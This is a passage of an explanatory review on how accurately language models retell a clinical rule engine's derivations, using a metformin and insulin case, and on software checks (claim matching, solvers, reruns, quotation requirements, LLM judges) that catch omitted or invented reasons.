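Templates nearly eliminated omissions but somewhat increased wrong information. Hattrori and colleagues explain that without a template, the model often left out the specific variables and theorems, so it had fewer chances to get them wrong. A low rate of false statements can therefore reflect vagueness. The grading also hides some omissions, because each sentence received only one label, and a sentence with both wrong and missing information was labeled as wrong.

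At 89% accuracy per step, errors still add up over a derivation. If errors were independent from step to step, about a third of six-step explanations would contain wrong or insufficient information, even with templates and the library. The metformin patient's explanation should be less likely to contain such errors, because steps in a mathematical proof are usually harder to describe than "27 is below 30".

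To turn lists of accurate sentences into readable text, the researchers had the model summarise 17 textbook proofs either all at once or branch by branch, combining the branch summaries afterwards. Coverage of the 108 key points was similar, with the branch-by-branch summaries capturing 87 fully and missing 10, and the single-pass summaries capturing 85 and missing 13. But 4 of the 17 single-pass summaries contained serious logical faults or reasoning that was not in the proof, while none of the branch-by-branch summaries did. One single-pass summary relied on a "prior conclusion" that it had never stated. For a long clinical derivation, it may be safer to have the model explain the metformin advice and the insulin advice separately.

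*A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization* (Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo, 2026) tested a similar mixture on a logic-program solver from the same family as s(CASP). The solver explained why a Sudoku cell could or could not hold a number, for example because the same number was already in that row. Mistral 3 24B then wrote a short explanation, either from the solver's raw output with a description of each predicate, or from template sentences. Seven experts compared 15 pairs of these explanations without knowing which method produced each one.

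The experts judged 82% of the texts correct when the model started from raw output and 92% when it started from template sentences. Outright errors fell from 7% to 2%, but the share they considered faithful to the solver's facts rose only from 73% to 79%. The model wrote the final version in both cases, so it could depart from the facts even when the template sentences were accurate. The experts also agreed less about faithfulness than about correctness. In a separate test on requests to a fashion shop, models that received no description of the predicates frequently left out critical names and values.

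### Length and tangled logic

A longer derivation has more parts that a model can leave out. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) had models explain single rules that software had found in a large database of general knowledge. A typical rule is that if a woman is a child's mother, her husband is probably the child's father. Each rule had two or three parts, counting the conclusion. Three people counted what GPT-3.5 Turbo left out or made up in each explanation.

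| Length of rule | Items missed per explanation | Items invented per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Three parts | 0.21 | 0.43 |

One extra part roughly tripled the numbers of missed and invented items. The researchers call these numbers negligible, and for browsing a database they may be. But if no explanation has more than one invented item, an average of 0.43 per explanation means that roughly two explanations in five have one, which a clinician would hardly accept.

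Much of the invention came from cryptic labels. The database joins some labels into long strings, and GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to make up extra people or relations to account for the pieces. Invented entities averaged 0.35 per explanation for rules with joined labels and 0.18 for rules with simple ones. Hospital software also has fields with obscure names, so clear labels may be an easy way to prevent invented justifications. Adding each variable's type to the prompt raised average correctness from 3.94 to 4.21 out of 5 but did not reduce invention overall.

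Length may matter less than structure. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, gave models a conclusion from an ontology and a mix of relevant and irrelevant definitions. The models had to find the relevant definitions and construct the proof. This is harder than retelling a finished derivation, and resembles the task a model faces when a designer supplies the rules and facts without the derivation.

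OpenAI's o4-mini found almost exactly the right definitions for 350 conclusions from SNOMED CT when half of the supplied material was irrelevant. When the prompt included inference rules and an example, 93% of its correctly formatted proofs were fully valid, compared with 72% for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Both models did well on simple chains (A is a kind of B, B is a kind of C, and so on), regardless of length.

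The models did worse when a single link required several definitions at once. Suppose an angiogram uses arterial dye, arterial dye is a contrast agent, and anything that uses a contrast agent is a contrast procedure. Proving that an angiogram is a contrast procedure requires all three definitions. The third part of a mined rule may cause trouble for a similar reason, since the model has to keep track of how the parts share variables.

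Irrelevant material hurt performance more. Yang and colleagues increased the number of irrelevant definitions for each relevant one from one to twenty, this time without examples or inference rules in the prompt. o4-mini's share of fully valid proofs fell from about 74% to 35%, counting badly formatted answers as failures. Writing the definitions in ordinary English instead of logical notation made little difference to how well the model picked out the relevant ones. Surplus guidelines similarly worsened MedDEx's treatment plans.

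o4-mini was much better at noticing missing definitions. When the researchers removed between one and four necessary definitions, it could still tell incomplete sets from complete ones (F1 of about 0.93). But as more were removed, it became up to 38% worse at identifying which of the remaining definitions were relevant. A model might therefore notice a gap in a derivation and still describe the rest of it badly.

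### Second reasons, exceptions and repeated runs

These experiments reveal little about the omission that could harm the metformin patient most, the loss of a second independent reason. Yang and colleagues used only the smallest set of definitions that proved each conclusion, even when other sets would have proved it too. Jobanputra and colleagues also used the smallest available proofs. A proof of that kind contains one route to the conclusion, so the model never had a second one to forget. Baldazzi and colleagues' software does extract every route, but they did not count what Llama 2 left out. (Arunkumar's study of refused benefits and refused computer access does look at omitted further reasons, and those results matter most for what a person can do about a refusal.)

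When two reasons are each sufficient for a conclusion, a model can omit one and still justify the conclusion. Omission rates measured on proofs with only one route to the conclusion could therefore easily be too low for clinical rules, where several contraindications often apply at once.

Exceptions have also received little attention. Yang and colleagues removed every definition that used negation, and only a few of the recipe proofs in *ProofTeller* use a logic that allows it. Evidence on exceptions that models leave out therefore has to come from clinical studies, in which the model usually makes the decision as well as explaining it.

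These studies also do not measure how much the reasons vary between runs. Jobanputra and colleagues fixed the random seed, and Yang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Both are sensible ways to make an experiment repeatable, but they suppress the variation that a hospital would need to know about. A hospital could easily measure it by having the model explain the same derivation twenty times and listing the reasons in each explanation.

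### The nearest clinical evidence

Intensive care doctors often have to choose whether to support a patient's breathing with high-flow oxygen through the nose or ventilation through a mask. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a summary of two guidelines, the patient's notes and measurements, and a statistical model's recommendation. Claude made its own recommendation and explained it. Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases.

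The recommendation fitted the guidelines in 19 cases. The explanation contained incorrect content in 3 cases (15%), all clinically significant, and lacked important clinical content in 6 (30%). The published totals are inconsistent. The paper's discussion of its limitations gives 30% as the combined rate of inaccuracies and omissions, but the results rate the possible harm from errors in 11 cases, when the 3 and 6 cases total at most 9. In 2 of those 11, the reviewers thought the error could lead to severe harm or death.

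Several of the reviewers' disagreements concerned possible reasons against using a mask that Claude had failed to recognise, namely right-sided heart failure, vomiting of blood and an altered mental state. The researchers had deliberately not focused on contraindications in the prompt because they expected doctors to check for them at the bedside.

The physicians compared each explanation with good clinical practice, and there was no derivation to compare it with, so the 30% is not a rate of unfaithfulness. If Claude ignored the vomiting of blood when it chose the mask, an explanation that also ignored it accurately described a poor decision. A rule engine with a rule about vomiting blood would have taken it into account, and the model would only have had to repeat it. The researchers also chose the cases to be varied and challenging. With only 20 cases, a result of 6 is compatible with a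 true rate between about 12% and 54%.

Ratings of accuracy also depend on who gives them. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* compared template answers with GPT-written ones about two programs, one that predicts diabetes risk and one that assesses loans. AI experts rated the GPT-written answers less accurate than the templates, while laypeople rated them more accurate. Even within each group, raters hardly agreed on accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the three most consistent experts scored 0.02 and the three most consistent laypeople 0.04. The raters of *ProofTeller*'s summaries reached 0.81 for faithfulness on a comparable scale, perhaps because they could check the summaries against a proof.

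### Filling in the blanks

The best clinical evidence on default assumptions comes from scores that doctors add up by hand. One such score, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

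A 70-year-old with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no earlier stroke scores 1 or 2 if the notes do not mention diabetes, so nobody can tell whether the patient is at high risk. If the notes instead recorded an earlier stroke, the total would be at least 3, and the patient would be at high risk with or without diabetes.

In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) wrote 94 cases like these for 16 clinical scores. They asked eight models whether each patient met the threshold, did not meet it, or could not be classified. They tested each model only on scores it had already explained correctly. With complete information, nearly every answer was right. The table gives the share of right answers when missing information made classification impossible.

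| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to reason step by step | Also told to admit uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| o3-pro | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | 60% | 77% |

A physician analysed the 125 errors that all eight models made when they reasoned step by step. In 102 of them, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item and drawn a firm conclusion from it. Asking a model to check its own answers did not help.

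Compared with the plain prompt, a more cautious prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the impossible cases from 64% to 86%, but lowered its score from 81% to 62% on cases where the answer was certain despite missing information. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the cautious prompt made models more hesitant in general but no better at recognising which gaps mattered.

These models were making decisions themselves. In the metformin case, the engine has already decided how to treat the blank entry on insulin, and the derivation labels it as an assumption, so a model that only has to copy the label has a much easier task. Still, a model that tends to fill in missing values is a poor choice for writing this sentence, because changing "none recorded" to "none" would change its meaning. Das and colleagues' experiment with merged categories of evidence showed that blurring such distinctions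 can change the advice.

Rewording the derivation in the prompt could make the model less likely to report a missing record as a confirmed absence. For example, "no contraindication to insulin" could be replaced with "insulin contraindications: no entry in record; assumed absent under R4", which contains the wording the reader needs. Nobody has tested this change, but the results with templates and with clearer labels both suggest it would help.

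### Older and newer models

Most of these figures come from models that were small or already old when the studies appeared. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are several generations out of date, and GPT-4.1-mini was a cheap model even when new. None of the experiments tests how well a current leading model retells a clinical derivation.

Stronger models generally described rules better. In the last round of *Rule2Text*, three models described the same 100 rules using step-by-step reasoning. Average correctness was 4.28 out of 5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.45 for GPT-4o mini and 4.67 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every model still did slightly worse on three-part rules than on two-part rules. Gemini occasionally added a note that a rule was "likely flawed". Such a note is an addition to the rule, but it could help a pharmacist who had mistyped R1's limit as 60 notice the mistake.

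For a derivation as short as the metformin patient's, a current model would probably omit and invent much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. How it would handle missing information is harder to predict. In *ClinDet-Bench*, whose newest models date from late 2025, GPT-5.2 recognised only 11% of the impossible cases with a plain prompt, while the much older GPT-4o recognised 57%. The difference nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, so a hospital that changes its model or its prompt would need to test the explanations again.

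## Whether the text can be checked against the derivation

Some designers would let the model write freely and have software check each explanation before anyone reads it. The software would reject an explanation that left out the angiogram before it could do harm. This suits rule engines because the derivation contains the reasons the text should give. Das and colleagues' validator caught all 450 faults that they planted in structured traces, but prose is harder to check because a program first has to work out what the sentences claim.

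### Matching claims in both directions

The most direct check splits the text into separate claims and looks for a derivation step that supports each one. A claim with no matching step is an addition. The checker then goes through the derivation and looks for each step in the text. A step with no matching claim is an omission. Two fractions give the result:

- Precision = claims that match the derivation ÷ all claims in the text
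- Recall = required steps that the text states ÷ all required steps in the derivation

Precision measures soundness, and recall measures completeness. Suppose a model writes this for the metformin patient:

> Withhold metformin because eGFR is 27, below the limit of 30, and because the drug can cause lactic acidosis. Since metformin is being withheld and HbA1c is 9.4%, over 9%, consider insulin. The patient has no contraindication to insulin.

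| Claim | Matching step |
|---|---|
| eGFR is 27, below the limit of 30 | Step 1 |
| The low eGFR is a reason to withhold metformin | Step 3 |
| Lactic acidosis is a reason to withhold metformin | None |
| Withholding metformin and an HbA1c of 9.4% are reasons to suggest insulin | Step 6 |
| The patient has no contraindication to insulin | None (step 5 is only about what the record shows) |

Three of the five claims match, so precision is 60%. The text states three of the six steps, so recall is 50%. It leaves out the contrast bar, the advice that follows from that bar, and the assumption about insulin.

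These percentages depend on how finely the checker divides the text. Splitting the first claim into "eGFR is 27" and "the limit is 30" raises precision to 4/6, or 67%, without changing a word of the explanation. A pass mark of 90% would also be risky, because a text explaining a forty-step derivation could omit both steps about the contrast and still have a recall of 95%. A safer rule would require a match for every claim and for every step that the designer has marked as necessary.

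Matching claims to steps also takes judgement. A lenient checker would match the last claim to step 5, which would raise precision to 80% and recall to 67% and hide the false assurance about insulin. The checker also has to compare how reasons combine, or it will accept a sentence that changes the connective, such as "The kidney result and the contrast together rule out metformin".

*VeriDx* (2026) describes a clinical version of this check for diagnoses written by a language model. The software extracts the diseases, evidence and planned tests from the text, then compares them with a stored profile of each disease. It labels every requirement in the profile as satisfied, unresolved or violated, and it never counts an unrecorded finding as negative. The profile sets out what a good diagnosis needs, so the check can find a missing test. Without a derivation to compare the text with, it can't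 show whether the text reports the inference that produced the diagnosis.

### What a one-way check lets through

Many checks look only at what the text contains, and the results from the industrial monitoring system with six automatic rules show the weakness of this approach. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* reports that 1,296 of 1,300 model-written explanations passed. The other four were missing a bracket in the required format. No explanation contained a number that was absent from the facts.

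The system's designer then rated 50 of the accepted explanations and judged 46 faithful. Of the other four, three described growing noise in an instrument as a constant bias, and one described a sudden jump as a bias or a drift. The designer also noticed, but did not mark as unfaithful, two explanations that said a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, which was actually the time between the first alarm and the decision. Both passed the rule on numbers because the number was real.

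Many of the faithful explanations contained almost no information. A measurement appeared in 14% of the smallest model's accepted texts and 65% of the largest model's. A typical text from the smallest model stated that the measured quantity had changed, "indicating a problem with the process". An equivalent for the metformin patient would be "Stop metformin because a safety rule applies". That sentence has perfect precision but gives the patient no usable reason. A system that checks only for additions favours vague writing, because a vague sentence contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

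### Translating the text back into logic

Another approach turns the explanation into logical statements and gives them to a solver. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) does this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A county that refuses or stops benefits must send the person a letter giving the legal basis.

OpenAI's o1 model translated the programme's regulations into formal rules, each linked to its source, and also translated the reasons in the county's letters. A solver then tested whether the rules, the facts of the case, the stated reasons and the decision were jointly consistent. When they were not, the solver returned a small set of conflicting rules, and the software looked up the provisions they came from.

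In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. He lived alone and received $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The case file gave the limit as $2,082. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and left the explanation unchanged, the solver found a conflict and pointed to the provision on income.

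They repeated this with 50 cases, ten from each of five areas of the regulations, testing each case once with its real decision and once with the decision reversed. The solver gave the right result about 98% of the time, and all the errors were in cases about students. Identifying the provision was harder, with F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

These results show that the framework can detect when an explanation supports the opposite decision. That fault is rare in explanations of a rule engine's decisions, because the model is given the decision and usually repeats it correctly. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did not test explanations that gave a wrong or incomplete reason for the right decision. They also used only cases that depended on a single provision, so no explanation could omit a second one.

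The San Diego case shows how an explanation can pass a solver's check without matching the reasoning behind the decision. The hearing record contains two income limits for a person living alone, $1,354 for ordinary eligibility and $2,082 for a wider category. The county's calculation listed the first limit, while the case file for the solver used the second. The man's income was above both, so the explanation would have passed the check with either limit.

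### Consistent, sufficient and actually used

A solver can put two different questions to an explanation:

- Consistency: can the rules, the stated reasons and the decision all be true together?
- Sufficiency: do the rules and the stated reasons force the decision? To find out, the solver assumes the opposite decision and looks for a contradiction.

"Withhold metformin because the patient is over 75" passes the consistency test, since nothing in R1 to R4 forbids withholding metformin from an older patient. It fails the sufficiency test, because those rules allow a 76-year-old with healthy kidneys and no planned scan to stay on the drug. The sufficiency test has to use only the engine's own rules. The CalFresh framework translates an explanation into a rule, such as "if over 75, withhold metformin", and if the test included that rule, any invented reason would be sufficient.

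Sufficiency is a much better test, but it still misses important errors. "Withhold metformin because of the contrast tomorrow" passes because the contrast alone forces the advice, so the solver doesn't check whether the explanation omits the eGFR. "Because eGFR is 27 and because of lactic acidosis" also passes, since adding a claim doesn't invalidate a proof. If the engine searched backwards and stopped at the rule barring metformin for poor kidney function, it never considered the contrast. An explanation that cited only the contrast would then be true and sufficient under the rules, but wrong about why the engine gave its advice. Identifying the reasons the engine used requires the derivation.

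The sufficiency test can detect when the text omits a default assumption. If the text justifies insulin with the HbA1c and the withheld metformin alone, the solver can find a case that fits the text but has a recorded contraindication, so the suggestion doesn't follow. To catch a default assumption stated as fact, the designer also needs separate symbols for "none recorded" and "none exists", because a translator with one symbol for both would erase the difference before the solver started.

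A solver's explanation of a conflict can also be incomplete. "Metformin can continue" contradicts the rules on eGFR and, independently, the rules on contrast. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla warn that the set of conflicting rules is not unique, so the solver may report only one of these conflicts. A pharmacist who corrected the text from that report could easily leave out the other.

### Changing the cited facts and rerunning the engine

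The method that *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes for VERDICT can also test explanations of a rule engine's advice. Software edits the record just enough that none of the cited reasons holds, then checks whether the engine's advice changes. A rule engine already works from structured facts, so the test doesn't need a model to rewrite a clinical note.

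| The text cites | Edited record | Advice on rerun | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast only | No angiogram | Still withhold, because eGFR is 27 | Fail: a reason is missing |
| eGFR and contrast | eGFR 60, no angiogram | No advice to withhold | Pass |
| eGFR, contrast and age over 75 | eGFR 60, no angiogram, age 70 | No advice to withhold | Pass, although the age is invented |

Changing an input and rerunning the engine catches a text that omits the low eGFR, an omission that could lead the patient to resume metformin after the scan. This test can also find a reason missing from the derivation. If a backward search had stopped after finding that the eGFR ruled out metformin, a text that cited only the eGFR would match the derivation. Raising the eGFR to 60 would make the engine search further, find the angiogram and give the same advice. Claim matching would miss the angiogram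 because it compares the text only with the original derivation.

Detecting inventions takes more runs. For the last row of the table, the software could start from the edited record and restore one fact at a time. Restoring the eGFR of 27 or the angiogram brings the advice back, but restoring the age does not. Rules such as R4 require several conditions at once, so the software has to start from the original record and change one fact at a time. Trying every combination of the cited facts works for both kinds of rule. This takes 8 runs for three facts and 1,024 for ten, which is practical if each run takes a fraction of a second.

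A cited fact that makes no difference in any combination is probably invented, but only if the text has already passed the test for missing reasons. Otherwise the checker could reject a true reason, as Bolla and colleagues' one-at-a-time deletions could. For example, if the text cited the eGFR but left out the contrast, the eGFR would look unused.

Reruns can also test a stated threshold. If the text gives the limit for eGFR as 45, the software can cancel the scan and enter an eGFR of 40. The engine should then withhold metformin, but it doesn't, so the stated limit is wrong. Reruns cannot check wording, however. "You must start insulin" and "we suggest insulin" cite the same facts, so the software would run the same tests for both. Reruns also cannot distinguish "no contraindication" from "none recorded", because entering a contraindication makes the engine withdraw the suggestion in either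 case.

An edited record should also describe a possible patient. An eGFR of 60 contradicts a diagnosis of advanced kidney disease, and if the diagnosis stays in the record, another rule may fire on it. Designers therefore need to list which facts must change together.

### Requiring a quotation

Software can require the model to attach a quotation and then search for it in the source, so it doesn't have to work out what a sentence means. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built such a system for checking medical bills. Fixed code checks the billing rules, such as how many times a doctor may charge for a service. A language model then reads the notes and decides whether they support each charge, contradict it, or lack required information.

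1. If the model decides that the notes support or contradict a charge, it must quote the words that show this.
2. The software keeps only quotations that appear in the notes exactly as the model gave them.
3. If none remain, the software withholds the model's verdict and records the reason.
4. The software works out the result for the whole bill from the recorded findings. It can't approve a bill while any finding is missing.

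The researchers tested four models that run on local computers, using 36 invented cases and a synthetic list of charges. In about 630 assessments across two versions of the system, the software withheld 21 verdicts because they lacked a valid quotation, although 19 of them were correct. In one case, the notes explicitly stated that the doctor had not carried out an examination that appeared on the bill. The model gemma4:31b rightly found a contradiction but supplied no quotation, so the system couldn't evaluate the bill.

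The contract had no consistent effect on accuracy. With medgemma:27b, it raised correct results from 19 to 22 and reduced wrongly approved bills from 14 to 5, compared with letting the model handle the whole bill at once. With gemma4:31b, correct results fell from 35 to 28. The models noticed more gaps when the system gave them a list of what the notes had to contain. Of 14 items with missing information, gemma4:31b recognised 13 with the list and 7 without it, and medgemma:27b recognised 5 with the list and none without. A checker for clinical explanations should probably receive a similar list of required steps.

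For the metformin patient, the derivation would be the source, and every reason in the text would need a quotation from it. A claim about age would fail because no step mentions age. But the check confirms only that the quoted words appear in the derivation, and Hölter and colleagues point out that a single matching letter or digit is enough to pass. The false claim that the patient has no contraindication to insulin could pass by quoting "No contraindication to insulin" from step 5. The full entry ends with "in the record", which makes it an assumption. Requiring quotations of whole entries would prevent this.

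A quotation can also be genuine but irrelevant. *EchoMERIT* (2026) describes a system for interpreting heart ultrasound scans that flags irrelevant evidence, such as evidence about the tricuspid valve used in an answer about the pulmonary valve. A clinical checker could likewise reject a sentence about metformin that quotes a step about insulin. Even then, a quotation check starts from the sentences in the text, so it can't find a reason that the text omits.

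### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge is the most flexible checker and the easiest to set up. A designer gives another model the explanation and the derivation and asks whether they match. In principle, the judge can catch every kind of error, including a suggestion that the explanation presents as an order, but it may miss some in practice.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six open models as judges of AI agents that use patient records. Ghafouri copied correct runs and planted one error in each copy, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check, to make 416 faulty runs. The main measure was how much more often a judge flagged faulty runs than their correct originals, with 1 as a perfect score.

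When the judges received only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe. They flagged faulty copies no more often than correct runs when the error had not changed the answer. Also giving the judges the agent's actions and retrieved data raised the score on those errors to 0.81 and cut false alarms to 7%. A judge of clinical explanations therefore needs the derivation as well as the decision.

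Also giving the judges the agent's own reasoning did not help overall. It lowered their score on misreported clinical values, the hardest errors to detect, by 0.18, perhaps because a fluent account made wrong values look right. Combining the judges with a rule-based checker that had access to the full record worked best, catching 97% of the planted errors.

Most of these errors were wrong or missing actions, and a missing reason may be harder to notice. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added and altered content but did little better than chance at detecting omissions.

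### How judges did on RGDT-Bench

The largest test of judges on incomplete reasons comes from law and administration. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 86,784 answers from six models to questions that depend on written rules. The questions covered public policy, contracts, administrative regulations and player transactions in US professional basketball. Each model received the rules and the facts, reasoned in writing and gave a decision.

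The researchers call the stated reasoning a warrant, and they compared each one with a reference that listed the judgements the case required. GPT-5.6 Sol first extracted the claims from the text. It did not receive the reference, which made it harder for it to fill gaps with the right answer. Fixed code then made five checks:

- Rule use: does each judgement rest on the right rules?
- Condition: does the text judge every required condition correctly, including those that the facts leave open?
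- Evidence: do the facts support each judgement?
- Aggregation: does the text combine all the required judgements in the way the rules prescribe?
- Outcome: is the decision right?

A warrant had to pass all five checks to count as complete. On average, 40.2% of correct decisions had incomplete warrants. The share was 24.8% for the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, and 76.7% for the worst, a small DeepSeek model. Failures in rule use contributed most, and about a third of the incomplete warrants failed more than one check. When the models had to find the relevant rules and facts in long extracts, the share of complete warrants fell by nearly 7 percentage points on average.

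Explicitly instructing the models to state every condition, rule and piece of evidence only reduced the share of incomplete warrants from 40.1% to 38.1%. Asking for the same content in labelled fields reduced it from 40.1% to 38.8%. A hospital therefore can't rely on such instructions instead of checking the text.

The benchmark has a strict standard for completeness. In one contract question, the answer was "no" if the contract contradicted any of three conditions. The model judged all three correctly but based its final answer only on the one that the contract contradicted. This argument was valid, but the benchmark marked it incomplete because the model hadn't explained the role of the other two. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the aggregation check, the average share of incomplete warrants was still 35.7%. Requiring further reasons is sensible for a clinical explanation, since "eGFR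 is below 30" is also a valid argument that leaves out the contrast.

Zhao and colleagues then tested eighteen existing evaluators, fifteen of them LLM judges. The judges received the question, the rules, the facts, the written reasoning, the decision, and detailed instructions on what a complete warrant contains. The table gives results for correct decisions only. Ranking is the chance that the judge scores a complete warrant above an incomplete one, so guessing gives 50%.

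| Judge | Ranking | Incomplete warrants detected | Complete warrants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 57.3% | 20.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56.0% | 9.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.6% | 14.9% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.9% | 10.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 50.9% | 31.5% | 69.0% |
| Warrant-RM, trained on the benchmark's labels | 69.2% | 33.6% | 84.2% |

The DeepSeek model had the best ranking score of the eighteen evaluators, at 57.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.5% when the test included wrong decisions, so much of its apparent skill came from spotting wrong answers. That skill is of little use here, because the engine supplies the decision and the evaluator only has to judge whether the text gives the reasons for it.

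One example resembles the problem of missing clinical information. A benefit required that a person had received treatment and would probably have been discharged from the army for a disability. The applicant's father had served in the army and lost a leg, but the facts included nothing about treatment or discharge. A model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged." It correctly concluded that the evidence was insufficient, but the facts did not support its judgement about the discharge. Three judges put the chance that the warrant was complete at 90%, 98% and 90%.

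Judges with these detection rates would make poor filters. If 400 of 1,000 explanations were incomplete and a hospital screened them with a judge that performs like GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge would stop 36 of the incomplete ones and 23 of the complete ones. Of the explanations that reached readers, 39% would still be incomplete, compared with 40% before screening. Warrant-RM, the evaluator the researchers trained for this task, would lower the share to about 35%, but it would also stop 95 complete explanations.

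Judging clinical text should be easier than the benchmark's task, because a hospital could give the judge the derivation's finished list of reasons, while the benchmark's judges had to work out from the rules which reasons the text needed. A judge that checks for six steps one by one is doing claim matching, and Ghafouri's results suggest that the extra information would help a lot. But neither study tested judges that had a rule engine's derivation, so before relying on such a judge, a hospital would need to plant omissions and measure how often the judge detects them.

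### When the checker misreads the text

Nearly all of these checks rely on a language model to interpret the text before any exact comparison begins. Claim matching needs a list of claims, a solver needs a translation of the text, and a rerun needs a list of the facts the text cites. Even if the later steps are flawless, their results depend on how accurately the model interpreted the text.

To check their automatic labels, Zhao and colleagues had three senior legal professionals review 720 answers. The reviewers' majority verdict matched the automatic label in 87.1% of cases, with agreement of 97.8% for contracts and 79.4% for basketball transactions. Replacing the automatic labels with the human ones changed the share of incomplete warrants by less than two percentage points for each type of question, because errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. This is reassuring for a benchmark's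 averages, but a filter judges each explanation separately, and wrongly withholding a sound explanation from one patient does not make up for giving a faulty one to another.

The extractor does more harm by reading in a reason that the text omits than by overlooking one that the text gives. If it overlooks a reason, the software rejects a good explanation and the hospital loses a little readability. If it adds one, a bad explanation passes. Adding a reason seems more likely when the extractor has the derivation in front of it, because the derivation shows what the text should contain. Withholding the reference from the extractor, as Zhao and colleagues did, is a simple precaution.

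A misreading is harder to detect when the same model makes it twice. In the CalFresh framework, o1 translates both the regulations and the county's explanation. If it dropped the same exception from both, the translations would agree and the solver would find no error. With a rule engine, the rules are already formal, so a model only has to translate the explanation. Using one model to write the explanation and another to extract its claims would reduce the remaining risk, though models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes.

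Designers can also rely less on the extractor. The writing model could label each sentence with the derivation steps it reports, and ordinary code could confirm that every required step has a label. This would catch an explanation with no sentence for the contrast bar, without any model reading the text. The label wouldn't show that the sentence reports the step correctly, so "The patient has no contraindication to insulin" could carry the label for step 5. The simplest remedy for a step like that is to have the software insert a fixed sentence about the assumption and the model write the rest.

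### What should happen after a failed check

The right response to an error depends on whether the text has added something or left something out. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes software that extracts rules from documents. It deletes any extracted rule that it cannot match to the source text, and it retries any passage that should have produced a rule but did not. An explanation checker could similarly delete unsupported sentences and ask the model to add missing steps. It would then have to check the whole text again, because deleting a sentence can remove a true reason along with an invented one.

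The number of attempts needs a limit because each retry gives an imperfect checker another chance to pass a faulty draft. If every draft were faulty and the checker missed one in ten, the chance of one passing within five attempts would be about 41%. *EchoMERIT* allows only a fixed number of self-corrections for recoverable errors.

After that, the software can print a template, as the industrial monitoring system does. When its designer simulated failures of the model's server, the operator received the template within 10.3 seconds. A template makes strict checking practical. When the billing system withheld a verdict, the bill stayed unresolved, so losing 19 correct verdicts mattered. A rule engine has already made its decision, so if an explanation fails the check, the reader only misses out on a better-written one.

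Some failures need a person to resolve them. If a rerun shows that the contrast also bars metformin and the derivation doesn't mention it, rewriting the text won't fix the problem, because the derivation is an incomplete record of the decision. A template filled from that derivation would also leave out the contrast. A person is also needed when the text repeatedly fails on one rule, because the rule itself may make no sense.

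*DIASENTINEL* (2026), which describes a diabetes screening system, shows how such a review could look. A panel between the report and the patient's data opens only if a check fails, and shows the report's claim next to the underlying fact. In one example, the developers altered a report to describe a patient's fasting glucose as rising, and the panel showed that the recorded trend was stable. The doctor can accept the system's finding or override it. For the metformin patient, "no contraindication to insulin" would appear beside "none in the record", and the doctor could ask the patient.

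## Whether a true reason is enough to act on

An explanation can match the derivation and still mislead its reader about what will happen next. Suppose a model tells the metformin patient only that the tablets were stopped because of the contrast. If the hospital then cancels the angiogram, the patient will expect to restart the tablets, even though their eGFR is still too low for metformin.

Real guidance on metformin has the same either-or form. *Patient Safety in Medical Imaging*, a joint paper by two European radiology bodies, gives nearly the same rules as R1 to R3. It says to stop metformin if the eGFR is below 30 or if the contrast goes into an artery, and to resume it after 48 hours if kidney function has not changed. van der Molen, Reimer and colleagues (2018), in *Post-contrast acute kidney injury. Part 2*, give a narrower version, in which contrast in an artery is enough reason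 to stop only if it reaches the kidneys nearly undiluted. *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)*, a German-language guideline, repeats their advice.

The condition for restarting metformin can mislead in the same way. A patient whose eGFR is 27 both before and after the scan has had no change in kidney function, so under that condition alone the patient would go back on metformin. But van der Molen and colleagues also note that metformin is not approved for anyone with an eGFR below 30.

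### Minimal sufficient reasons

A set of facts from a patient record is sufficient if the engine would make the same decision for every possible record with the same values for those facts. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any fact would make it insufficient. The eGFR of 27 and the angiogram are each minimal sufficient reasons, but the pair is not, because either fact is sufficient alone.

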